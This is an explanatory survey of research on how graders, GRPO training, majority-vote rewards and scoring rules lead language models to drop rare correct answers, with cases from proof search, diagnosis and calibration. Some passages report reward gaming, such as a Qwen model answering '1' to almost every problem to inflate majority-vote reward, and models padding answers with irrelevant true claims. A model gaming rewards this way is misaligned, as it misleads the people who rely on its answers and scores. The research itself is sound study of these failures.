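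For screening, the right cutoff depends on what happens after a flag. If 5% of 10,000 patients at a first visit had a rare disease, RareAlert at its published error rates would flag 389 of those 500 patients and about 618 people without one. About 61% of its flags would be wrong, or fewer than two false alarms for each patient found. That rate is reasonable if a flag leads to a second look at the record, but too high if it leads to surgery. The RareAlert team suggests adjusting the cutoff to local resources and tolerance for false alarms.

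Adding an unlikely disease to a list has small drawbacks. RaDaR's list has only five places, which its developers chose so that doctors would read it, so each unlikely disease takes the place of another. The confident errors in the trial also point to a risk that a physician may treat a suggestion as a conclusion. Marking a disease as "unlikely, but test for it because it is treatable" would at least keep its probability separate from the reason for listing it.

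## Proof search with an exact checker, and training on majority votes

Panels of medical specialists sometimes agree on a wrong diagnosis, and a grader that relies on their answer repeats the mistake. Proof checkers such as Lean and Isabelle avoid this problem by testing each step of a formal proof against the rules of logic, so they accept a valid proof even if nearly everyone expected the opposite result. They can still check the wrong statement if someone translates the problem badly. If training on their results makes rare correct proofs rarer, the training method is responsible, because the checker isn't biased against rare proofs.

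### The Jacobian counterexample

In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that the Jacobian conjecture, an old and well-known problem in algebra, is false. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports that the announcement credited the AI system Claude Fable with work leading to the counterexample.

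The conjecture is about maps that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches space near each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the map can be reversed. The counterexample has a determinant of −2 everywhere, but it can't be reversed because it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same output, (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone can check this by hand. For example, the map's third output is 2x − 3x²y − x³z, and at the second point this equals 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0.

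Terence Tao (2026) called this "an extremely quick verification" in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*. Ramos and colleagues independently confirmed the result in Isabelle.

A grader that relied on plausibility could easily have rejected the counterexample. The blog post *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026) reports that when Claude was asked what most mathematicians had believed before the counterexample was found, it replied that none had been found. ChatGPT had similarly denied that Maduro had been captured.

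Some doubt was reasonable before anyone did the arithmetic. Suppose that only 1 in 10,000 announced counterexamples to famous conjectures is right, and that a checker accepts every correct one and one in a billion incorrect ones. Acceptance then raises the odds that a counterexample is right from 1:9,999 to about 100,000:1, so the low base rate hardly matters.

But a checker can't find the counterexample. Tao notes that for a map of this degree, about 1,300 coefficients of the determinant have to cancel, while a polynomial of the same degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust (360 for the three that make up the map). He concludes that brute force was highly unlikely to find the counterexample. A model trained with a checker has the same difficulty, because it can earn a reward only for proofs it manages to write.

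### How GRPO works

The usual way to train a model on a checker's verdicts is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. For each problem, it works like this:

1. The model writes a group of attempts, often 16 or 32.
2. The checker gives each attempt a score of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score and divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. The result is the attempt's advantage.
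4. The optimizer makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A clipping rule stops the push once an attempt's probability has changed by a set proportion, such as 20%, and developers often add a KL penalty.

If every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

The formula gives extra weight to rare successes. In a group of 16, a lone correct answer has an advantage of 3.87, compared with 1 for each correct answer when half the group succeeds. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) warns that part of this boost can go to lucky guesses. That should be less of a problem for formal proofs, because a lucky guess is unlikely to pass a check of every step.

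The extra weight can't help a proof that never appears in the group, though. If each attempt finds a correct proof with probability p, the chance that a group of G attempts contains at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^G.

| Chance of a correct proof per attempt | At least one in 32 attempts | At least one in 512 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 97% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 28% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3% | 40% |
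| 1 in 10,000 | 0.3% | 5% |

If a model produces a proof once in 1,000 attempts, a training group of 32 attempts will therefore miss it 97% of the time. A mathematician who ran the model 512 times would have a 40% chance of finding it.

### Correct proofs that training neglects

GRPO can neglect rare proofs even when they do appear. He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, trained a model that writes Lean proofs on 9,600 problems, with 32 attempts at each. On 200 other theorems, the trained model did much better than the original with up to 16 attempts, but worse with hundreds.

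To find out why, He and colleagues ranked the attempts at 800 training problems by their probability under the original model, then checked which correct proofs had become more likely by the end of training. The more likely a correct proof was at the start, the more often training had raised its probability, a pattern they call rank bias. Training almost never raised the probability of the least likely correct proofs, even though the checker had accepted them.

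He and colleagues suspect that the optimizer causes this. The GRPO objective doesn't explain it, because all correct proofs in a group have the same advantage, and raising a rare proof's probability by 20% takes less total probability than doing the same for a common one. Taking two or three training steps on each batch helped, probably because the first step pushes the likely proofs to the clipping limit and later steps affect the rest.

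Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) emphasize repeated sampling in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*. If a group contains ten copies of one correct solution and one copy of another, the first is reinforced ten times as much, so it appears even more often in the next group. In a small simulation with three correct answers, nearly all the probability ended up on the one that was most likely at the start. When all three started equally likely, chance determined which one became dominant.

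*The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) concludes instead that, in an idealized version of GRPO, correct answers keep their relative probabilities unless random drift disturbs them. The two analyses seem to assume different updates. In the idealized version, the probabilities of all correct answers grow by the same percentage, while in Lochab and colleagues' model, those of the more common ones grow by a larger percentage. This difference fits the suspicion that rank bias comes from the optimizer rather than the objective.

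### A bonus for unlikely proofs

He and colleagues' remedy is to reduce the reward for correct proofs that the model already finds likely:

reward for a correct proof = 1 − 0.25 × (G − rank) / G

Here G is the group size, and rank runs from 0 for the most likely attempt to G − 1 for the least likely. In a group of 32, a correct proof gets a reward of 0.75 if it is the most likely attempt and 0.99 if it is the least likely. A wrong proof gets 0, however unlikely it is.

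The change can even make a common correct proof less likely. If 31 of 32 attempts are correct, the average reward is about 0.84, so a correct proof that earns 0.75 is below average. In such a group, correctness doesn't determine the direction of every update, although He and colleagues write that it still does.

The table shows how many of the 9,600 training problems each version solved within 32 attempts when first given each problem.

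| Version | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Original model, no further training | 7,707 |
| Standard GRPO | 7,860 |
| Two steps per batch | 8,008 |
| Bonus for unlikely proofs | 8,023 |
| Bonus and two steps per batch | 8,065 |

The last three versions also had a stronger KL penalty. In a control run, that penalty alone prevented the losses at large numbers of attempts but brought little improvement over the original model, so it doesn't explain the gains. The bonus slightly lowered success with only one or two attempts.

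After a larger training run with both changes, the model proved 88.8% of the 200 held-out theorems within 128 attempts, compared with 83.1% for the original model. On miniF2F, a standard benchmark of formal math problems, the share proved rose only from 49.2% to 50.6%.

These proofs are rare in that the model seldom writes them. Some may be ordinary arguments in unusual wording, and the theorems they prove needn't be surprising. But when the only known proofs of a hard theorem are ones the model is unlikely to write, neglecting them means failing to prove a true statement.

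### One coloring out of many

*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards), an October 2026 study by d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, directly measured whether models lose correct solutions. The researchers wrote problems with many right answers, such as coloring a graph so that no connected points share a color. Their verifier checks whether a solution is correct and identifies which one it is, so different wording doesn't count as a different solution.

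They measured diversity as the chance that two correct answers to a problem are different solutions. It is 0.5 if a model divides its correct answers evenly between two solutions, and about 0.1 if 95% of them are the same. For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, diversity fell in 14 of 15 comparisons across five kinds of problem and three training methods. Before training, the model solved 73 of 128 Python problems in more than one way. After training with a variant of GRPO, it did so for as few as 22.

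Leading models also give few different solutions. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 128 graph-coloring problems eight times each and got all 1,024 answers right, but it averaged only 1.16 different colorings per problem. D'Aliberti and colleagues couldn't show which stage of training caused this because they didn't have access to earlier versions of the model.

Their remedy, replay, stores one example of each correct solution the model finds and trains on all the stored solutions equally often. This raised both accuracy and diversity on average across model sizes, but it can't preserve a solution the model never finds.

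All these solutions are correct, so only variety is lost. But that loss can leave a model without a correct answer when the problem changes. In one test, the team removed an option from each problem, such as one of the colors, and checked whether any of the model's eight earlier answers still worked. Models trained with replay were more likely to have an answer that still worked.

### When the most common answer counts as correct

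Many questions have no exact checker or known answer. In test-time reinforcement learning, the model answers each question many times, and training treats the most common answer as correct. An answer's grade therefore depends directly on how common it is.

Suppose 45% of a model's answers to a problem are the same wrong answer, 30% are right, and the rest are spread among other wrong answers. The table compares the advantages GRPO would assign with an exact checker and with a majority vote.

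| Answer | Share of attempts | Advantage with a checker | Advantage with a vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common wrong answer | 45% | −0.65 | +1.11 |
| Right answer | 30% | +1.53 | −0.90 |
| Other wrong answers | 25% | −0.65 | −0.90 |

The right answer earns no reward under the vote. This puts its score below the group's average, so training makes it less likely. The next vote will then tend to favor the wrong answer by a wider margin.

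As on TruthfulQA, taking more samples makes this worse. The right answer would, by luck, get more votes than the common wrong one in about 14% of groups of 32 samples, but in only 0.2% of groups of 256. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that for questions with two possible answers, the chance that a group's majority differs from the model's usual answer shrinks exponentially as the group grows.

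*What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) proposes rewarding the top answer only when it has a large share of the votes and a clear lead. This rule would probably prevent the damage in the 45-to-30 example, but it can't detect a wrong answer that nearly all the samples share.

### When wrong votes cancel out

Training on majority votes can still work surprisingly well in math. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) explain this in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* by looking at whole batches of problems. All of a model's answers depend on the same parameters, so training on one problem affects the others. In a typical batch, a problem's own reward accounts for less than 1% of the change in its answer. If the wrong votes push the parameters in unrelated directions, their effects mostly cancel, while the effects of the right votes add up.

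To test this, they compared the update from each kind of reward with the update from true rewards. In the table, 1 means the two updates point in the same direction and 0 means they are unrelated. Estimates can slightly exceed 1 because of sampling error.

| Reward | Share of rewards that are wrong | Agreement with true rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| True rewards, some reversed at random | 20% | 1.01 |
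| True rewards, some reversed according to response length | 20% | 0.29 |
| True rewards, more reversed according to response length | 31% | −0.13 |

This supports the suspicion that random errors are easier to tolerate than consistent ones. A bias toward familiar answers would be a consistent error, since it favors the same kind of answer on every question. The size of the bias also matters, since an ordinary reward model with its own consistent preferences still scored 0.98 on these math problems.

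Majority-vote training also corrected some wrong majorities. Of 66 hard problems on which the original model's most common answer was wrong, 13 had a correct majority after 20 training steps, although the model hadn't trained on them. On a broader set of 500 problems, training on majority votes raised the share with a correct majority from 74.7% to 77.2%, while training on true rewards raised it to 84.5%.

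Wilson and colleagues trained only one model, for a short time, and they expect the method to fail where errors follow a shared pattern. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) reports an extreme case in which a small Qwen model came to answer "1" to almost every math problem during majority-vote training. Its reward rose because its answers agreed with each other, while its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, about the share of problems whose correct answer was 1.

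*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the share of questions with a wrong majority rises sharply with difficulty. Polling different models doesn't necessarily help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, though at least one model was right on 98.4%. The benchmark involved no training, but it suggests that legal questions could produce shared errors that voting doesn't cancel out.

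### The surprisingly popular answer

Counting votes differently can sometimes recover a correct answer that only a minority knows. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes, probably because it is a large and famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg.

They also asked people to predict how others would vote. People who said "yes" expected nearly everyone to agree, while those who said "no" expected to be in the minority. As a result, "no" got more votes than people had predicted on average. The surprisingly popular rule picks the answer whose share of votes exceeds the average prediction, so it picks "no".

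Prelec and colleagues explain the rule with two possible worlds. Suppose 60% of people would say yes if Philadelphia weren't the capital, and 90% would if it were. People know these figures but not which world they live in, so they predict that between 60% and 90% will say yes. Philadelphia isn't the capital, so only 60% say yes, less than predicted. The right answer always gets a larger share of votes in the world where it is true than in the one where it is false, so its actual share is higher than predictions that fall between the two.

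The proof assumes a very large group of people who reason by Bayes' rule, share the same background knowledge and know how votes would divide in each world. The voting rule tolerates some departures from these assumptions. For example, people who can't predict the vote and guess 50–50 only move the result closer to an ordinary majority vote. But the voting rule can't find a true answer if nobody in the group has evidence for it.

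Across 490 questions, the rule made 21% fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general trivia. Most predicted votes on the trivia questions were close to even, so the rule could rarely change the outcome.

In the most relevant test for rare truths, art professionals judged whether 20th-century artworks were worth more than $30,000. For a $100,000 work, the average professional had a 30% chance of correctly saying yes, but a majority vote was right only about 10% of the time. Each professional could reasonably allow for expensive works being rare, but a majority vote counts that base rate once per voter, which penalizes the rare answer more than the odds justify. The surprisingly popular rule largely removed this bias by accepting "expensive" with about 25% of the vote.

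The rule has been less useful for language models. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) found that the rule did no better than an ordinary vote among models, and suggests this is because capable models have fewer of the systematic biases that it corrects in people. The Colombian law results make that explanation doubtful for some subjects.

The rule may have a more basic problem with repeated answers from a single model. People who know about Harrisburg have information that the majority lacks, and they know they are in the minority. Samples from one model come from the same parameters, so a minority answer may reflect only chance in the sampling. The rule would work only if the samples with the right answer also predicted the vote differently from the others, for instance because their reasoning included a fact that the others lacked.

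## Calibration and the way answers are scored

Even an unbiased grader that has the correct answers can train a model to stop mentioning a rare possibility. Suppose many patients have identical records, but 90% have a common condition and 10% have a rare one, and no available evidence distinguishes the two groups. The grader has each patient's true diagnosis and gives the model one point for naming it.

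| Strategy | Average score |
|---|---|
| Always name the common condition | 0.90 |
| Name each condition as often as it occurs | 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 |
| Always name the rare condition | 0.10 |

A model that names the common condition with probability x scores 0.1 + 0.8x on average. This score rises with x, so training pushes x towards 1. Each answer is still the best single guess for that patient, but the model's answers no longer show that one patient in ten has something else, which a doctor would want to know before ruling out further tests.

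A KL penalty only slows this down. If the reference model starts with the correct odds of 9 to 1, the perfectly optimized model's odds are 9 × e^(0.8 / β), or about 20 to 1 when β is 1 and about 27,000 to 1 when β is 0.1. Raters who favor familiar text would raise the odds further.

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) proves that a model can maximize a reward for correctness alone by putting all its probability on one response. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, adds that when several responses are valid, infinitely many other distributions receive the same reward, and that a KL penalty close to zero selects the one that keeps the base model's proportions among the valid responses. But the penalty preserves those proportions only among answers that are equally likely to be marked correct, and the rare diagnosis is marked correct only a tenth of the time.

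### Scoring a stated probability

The model can keep the information if it states a probability and the grader scores that. A scoring rule is called proper if the average penalty is lowest when the stated probability equals the true one. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, describe two well-known examples. If q is the stated probability that a patient has the rare condition, the penalties are:

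- Brier score: (1 − q)² if the patient has it, and q² if not
- logarithmic score: −ln q if the patient has it, and −ln(1 − q) if not

| Stated probability of the rare condition | Average Brier penalty | Average logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.100 | infinite |
| 1% | 0.098 | 0.470 |
| 10% | 0.090 | 0.325 |
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.693 |

Both penalties are lowest at 10%, but the Brier penalty is only slightly higher at 0%. The difference is even smaller for rarer conditions, because the extra Brier penalty is the square of the error in the stated probability. For a disease that affects 1 patient in 10,000, calling it impossible adds only 0.00000001 to the expected penalty. Under the logarithmic score, the same mistake has an infinite expected penalty, and even saying "one in a million" adds about 0.0004. A proper score can therefore reward a model very little for getting a small probability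 right.

### Calibration before and after post-training

Pretraining uses a logarithmic score, penalizing the model by the negative log of the probability it gave to the actual next token. This helps explain why base models are often well calibrated. If a model gave its top answers 70% probability but was right only 60% of the time, it could lower its penalty by shifting some of that probability to other answers.

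Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested whether calibration extends from tokens to the meaning of answers in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They sampled many answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. Base models were reliably well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not when they reasoned step by step first. Instruction-tuned models were not reliably well calibrated in any format. The researchers propose that a model can adjust its confidence during pretraining only if it can predict its answer before it starts writing.

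In 2023, OpenAI published calibration plots for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, the best-known comparison of a model before and after post-training. The pretrained model's probabilities closely matched how often each option was right, and reinforcement learning made the match worse. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints the plots.

Newer models have the same problem. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of six open models on MMLU. The table gives results for the tuned versions in their normal chat format. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so 0 is perfect.

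| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned | Calibration error, base | Calibration error, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Every model became more accurate and less well calibrated. In each family, the larger model ended up better calibrated than the smaller one, so calibration error could be even lower in today's leading models. The comparison requires a base version of each model, so it covers only open models, the newest of which came out in 2025.

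Part of the error comes from the chat format. Models were on average 16 to 27 percentage points more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's. But most of the error remained without the chat format. *BaseCal* (2026) cites evidence that both instruction tuning and preference training cause overconfidence. Reward models that penalize hedging would probably add to it.

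Overconfidence matters for rare truths because a model that gives its first choice too much probability leaves too little for the alternatives, one of which is sometimes true. The MMLU results don't show whether improbable right answers lose more probability in tuning than other right answers do. To find out, researchers could group the right answers by their probability under the base model and check how much each group lost.

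### Paying for honest confidence

Damani and colleagues changed the reward so that a model has a reason to report its confidence honestly. The model gives an answer and a confidence q, and receives

reward = (1 if correct, otherwise 0) − Brier penalty for q

If an answer has probability p of being right and the model honestly states p, the average reward is p², so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its confidence honestly. The logarithmic score doesn't create the same incentive because its penalties are unbounded. With that score, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would get an average reward of −0.19, while nonsense with a stated confidence of zero would get 0. By this calculation, nonsense gets a higher average reward whenever the best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right.

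They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each need facts from two paragraphs. To create uncertainty, they removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions. They also tested the model on six other question sets.

| Training reward | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on other tests | Calibration error on other tests |
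|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The calibration reward nearly eliminated calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by about one point. On math problems, the error was 0.10 instead of 0.26, with almost the same accuracy. These figures measure the confidence a model states in words, which was poorly calibrated even before training. They therefore don't contradict the finding that base models' answer probabilities are well calibrated. The error on unfamiliar tests was still large, at 0.21, and the trained model sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers.

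For the patients in the opening example, the best response under this reward is to give the common condition with 90% confidence. The doctor then knows there is a 10% chance of something else, but the response doesn't name the rare condition.

### Asking for a list

Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, trained models to name several answers at once. In one of their tests, DDXPlus, a model is given a brief description of a patient's symptoms and history and has to name the plausible diagnoses. They took three samples from a model trained to give one answer and compared them with a list of three from a model rewarded for every correct answer it listed.

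| Training and prompt | Correct diagnoses per set of three | Accuracy of a single answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trained and asked for one answer, sampled three times | 0.62 | 50% |
| Trained for one answer, asked for three | 0.67 | 42% |
| Trained and asked for three answers | 0.79 | 42% |

(For lists, the last column counts only the first answer.)

The list-trained model found more of the plausible diagnoses, but its first answer was right less often. Asking for a list seems to have caused that loss, because the model trained to give one answer lost the same eight points when it had to name three (middle row). Training on lists then added correct diagnoses without lowering first-answer accuracy further.

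Adding a Brier penalty for each stated confidence made the lists well calibrated on DDXPlus, with an error of 0.02 for whether a list contained a right answer. It worked badly on HotpotQA, where the model tended to give its three answers confidences that added up to 100%, although the right answer was on the list less than 30% of the time. An example list for a patient coughing up blood has the same flaw. It gives tuberculosis 40%, pneumonia 30% and bronchitis 30%, which leaves no probability for any other disease, and a rare diagnosis would usually be among those left out. Puri and colleagues don't break down their results by how common the diagnoses are.

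### Models that can describe a distribution but not sample from it

A model may have learned about the 10% even if it never gives the rare answer. Zhang and colleagues' experiment with US states suggested this, and Jang, Kim and Lee studied it directly in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (July 2026). They asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and it answered A in all 200 trials. When they asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it chose 42 in 78% of trials.

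The researchers measured error by total variation distance, which is 0 when two distributions match and 1 when they don't overlap. In the 90/10 example, always naming the common condition would give an error of 0.1. GPT-4o's average error over five tasks was at least 0.43 with every prompt that asked for one sample at a time, including prompts that walked it through a sampling procedure. When they asked it to write out the distribution, the error was 0.03.

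The second task is much easier because the prompt already stated the distribution. Jang and colleagues ran a more informative test on real survey questions. They had GPT-4o answer 100 Pew survey questions as 100 different invented respondents, and the combined answers had an error of 0.46 against the real ones. When they asked it once for the population's answers, the error was 0.22.

Post-training makes the sampling problem worse. In the Olmo 2 family, the average error was 0.24 for the base model, 0.32 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after reinforcement learning. A Mistral model whose developers describe only supervised fine-tuning also sampled much worse than its base model. This adds to the evidence that the range of models' answers narrows before any grader scores them. The base models also sampled unreliably, and all the models in these comparisons were small.

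Ordinary rewards can't fix this, since they score one answer at a time and a distribution only shows up over many answers. Giving a whole group of answers one score doesn't work in GRPO either, because a model learns nothing from identical rewards. In September 2026, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, proposed a solution that gives each answer its own reward:

reward = 2 × (target share of this answer − its share among the other answers in the group)

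Suppose the target is 90/10 and 63 of 64 attempts name the common condition. Each of those gets about −0.17, while the single attempt that names the rare condition gets +0.20, so training makes the rare answer more likely. As with rare proofs, the method can't reinforce an answer that never appears in the group.

The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model this way. Before training, the model gave heads a probability of 67.8% when asked to simulate a coin that lands heads 0.5% of the time. Training cut that to 4.1%, still about eight times the target. On types of distribution it hadn't trained on, its median error above that of a perfect sampler fell from 0.59 to 0.38, and its general ability barely changed. The size of the reward matters for rare outcomes. Arabi and colleagues show that a simpler reward, based only on whether an answer is too common or too rare, would push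 an outcome with a target of 0.1% up to about 1.1%.

Better sampling is useful for simulating surveys or generating varied data, but it is the wrong aim when a patient asks once. A model that samples faithfully is right 82% of the time, compared with 90% for one that always names the more common condition, and the patient still hears about only one condition. The method also needs someone to supply the target distribution, so a model can't learn from it how common a disease is.

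### Facts that appear once in training

Graders have some reason to doubt obscure claims from a language model. Kalai and colleagues show why with arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which a model can't work out from a pattern. Suppose a training set contains 1,000 mentions of birthdays, and 200 of them are about people it mentions only once. The chance that the next mention is about someone new is then about 20%, by a statistical estimate credited to Alan Turing. The model has no information about that person's birthday, so its guess has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

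They conclude that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact bound is

error rate ≥ share seen once − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − calibration gap

where N is the number of training examples. With a 20% share and no calibration gap, this guarantees an error rate of about 18% for 100 million examples but only 8% for a million.

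The formula includes the calibration gap because a model can avoid these errors by being badly calibrated. A model that always says "I don't know" makes no false claims, but it predicts text poorly. An earlier version of the argument, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), didn't allow for such answers. In simulations, *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) found that false statements rose roughly in line with the share of facts seen once. Giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples made the model less well calibrated but halved its false statements in some cases.

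So a grader that can't check a claim is right to trust it less when few texts mention its subject. But this argument doesn't justify distrusting an answer because it is surprising. In the birthday example, every date is equally likely, so a wrong date looks as typical as the right one. As with rare diseases, a fact that few texts mention isn't necessarily improbable.

Disagreement between samples may be a better warning sign. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

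### Tests that reward guessing

Post-training could teach models to admit when they don't know such facts, but the way most tests score answers discourages this. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten widely used benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but possibly less than it gave a fair answer containing a false claim. If a wrong answer and an admission of ignorance both score zero, even a guess with a 1% chance of being right raises the expected score. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) likewise blames much of the damage to calibration on benchmarks that measure only accuracy.

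Kalai and colleagues propose that each question state a confidence threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t / (1 − t), so answering pays only if the chance of being right is above t. At a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3 points. (The paper says 2, which doesn't match its own formula.)

This would discourage bluffing, but no threshold would make the rare condition the best answer. With a 75% threshold, naming the common condition earns 0.6 points on average and naming the rare one loses 2.6. With a 95% threshold, "I don't know" is the best answer. Either way, the doctor doesn't learn that the rare condition has a 10% chance.

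Credit for abstaining can also be too generous. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, tested KnowRL, a published model whose training reward gave 2 points for a right answer, 1 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Under that reward alone, a model should answer only when it is more than two-thirds sure. KnowRL's score on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, but the score excluded the questions it declined to answer, which were most of the test.

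Badhe and colleagues warn that preference training teaches models to hedge or abstain on obscure questions. This is compatible with the argument that training rewards guessing, because rewards differ in how they score a wrong answer compared with no answer.

### Rewards that ignore omissions

A long answer can avoid errors by leaving things out. Wang, Yang and colleagues studied this in *From Refuse to Richness* (August 2026) by training Qwen3-4B with a reward of 1 if an answer contained no unsupported or contradicted sentence, and 0 otherwise. They also measured coverage, the share of key points on a checklist that the answer included.

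| Result | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with every claim supported | 0.214 | 0.412 |
| Coverage of key points | 0.459 | 0.334 |
| Factual claims per answer | 16.0 | 11.7 |

Under this reward, an extra sentence can never raise the expected reward. A sentence that is 99% likely to pass lowers it by 1%, and one that is 10% likely to pass lowers it by 90%. A model that learned this perfectly would cut its least certain claims first, and rare truths would often be among them. A statement such as "One in ten patients like this has the rare condition" might pass the check easily, but including it would not raise the reward.

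Wang and colleagues don't classify the omitted claims by rarity, so their published results don't show whether those claims were rare truths. The results for each benchmark, averaged here over their two AI judges, give some clues.

| Benchmark | Coverage before | Coverage after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a supplied document | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Long answers on factual topics | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Biographies with a source text | 0.59 | 0.61 |
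| Biographies from memory | 0.39 | 0.04 |

Biographies written from memory, which seem the most likely place to lose obscure facts, account for most of the drop. The factuality reward can't be the specific cause, because coverage in these biographies fell to about 0.05 even when the researchers rewarded coverage alone. The share of them with every claim supported also fell, from about 10% to under 1%, so the model wasn't trading completeness for accuracy.

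The questions about a document are better evidence that the reward causes omissions. The model made half as many claims, and the share of fully supported answers rose from 44% to 81%. But the document contained the missing information, and the checklist gives most of its credit to points marked as essential. The score therefore mostly measures the loss of central facts, which may or may not have been improbable. The model could omit a rare truth that wasn't on the checklist without affecting its score.

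A second model, based on Llama 8B, lost coverage on all four benchmarks. Its average coverage fell from 0.364 to 0.163 in the paper's summary, but to 0.223 in the detailed results, which seem to swap two of the reward variants.

Rewarding a model for making more supported claims isn't enough to solve the problem, because the model can add true statements that don't answer the question. Amatya and colleagues found such statements in 36% of the biographies from a model trained with this kind of reward. They retrained the same Llama model with each of five factuality methods and concluded that none of the resulting models significantly outperformed the original.

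Wang and colleagues had more success with a reward that combined factual support, coverage of the checklist and a small bonus for relevance. Training with it raised Qwen's coverage to 0.499 and its share of fully supported answers to 0.273. Two language models wrote the checklists, so a rare but true point would earn credit only if one of them had included it.
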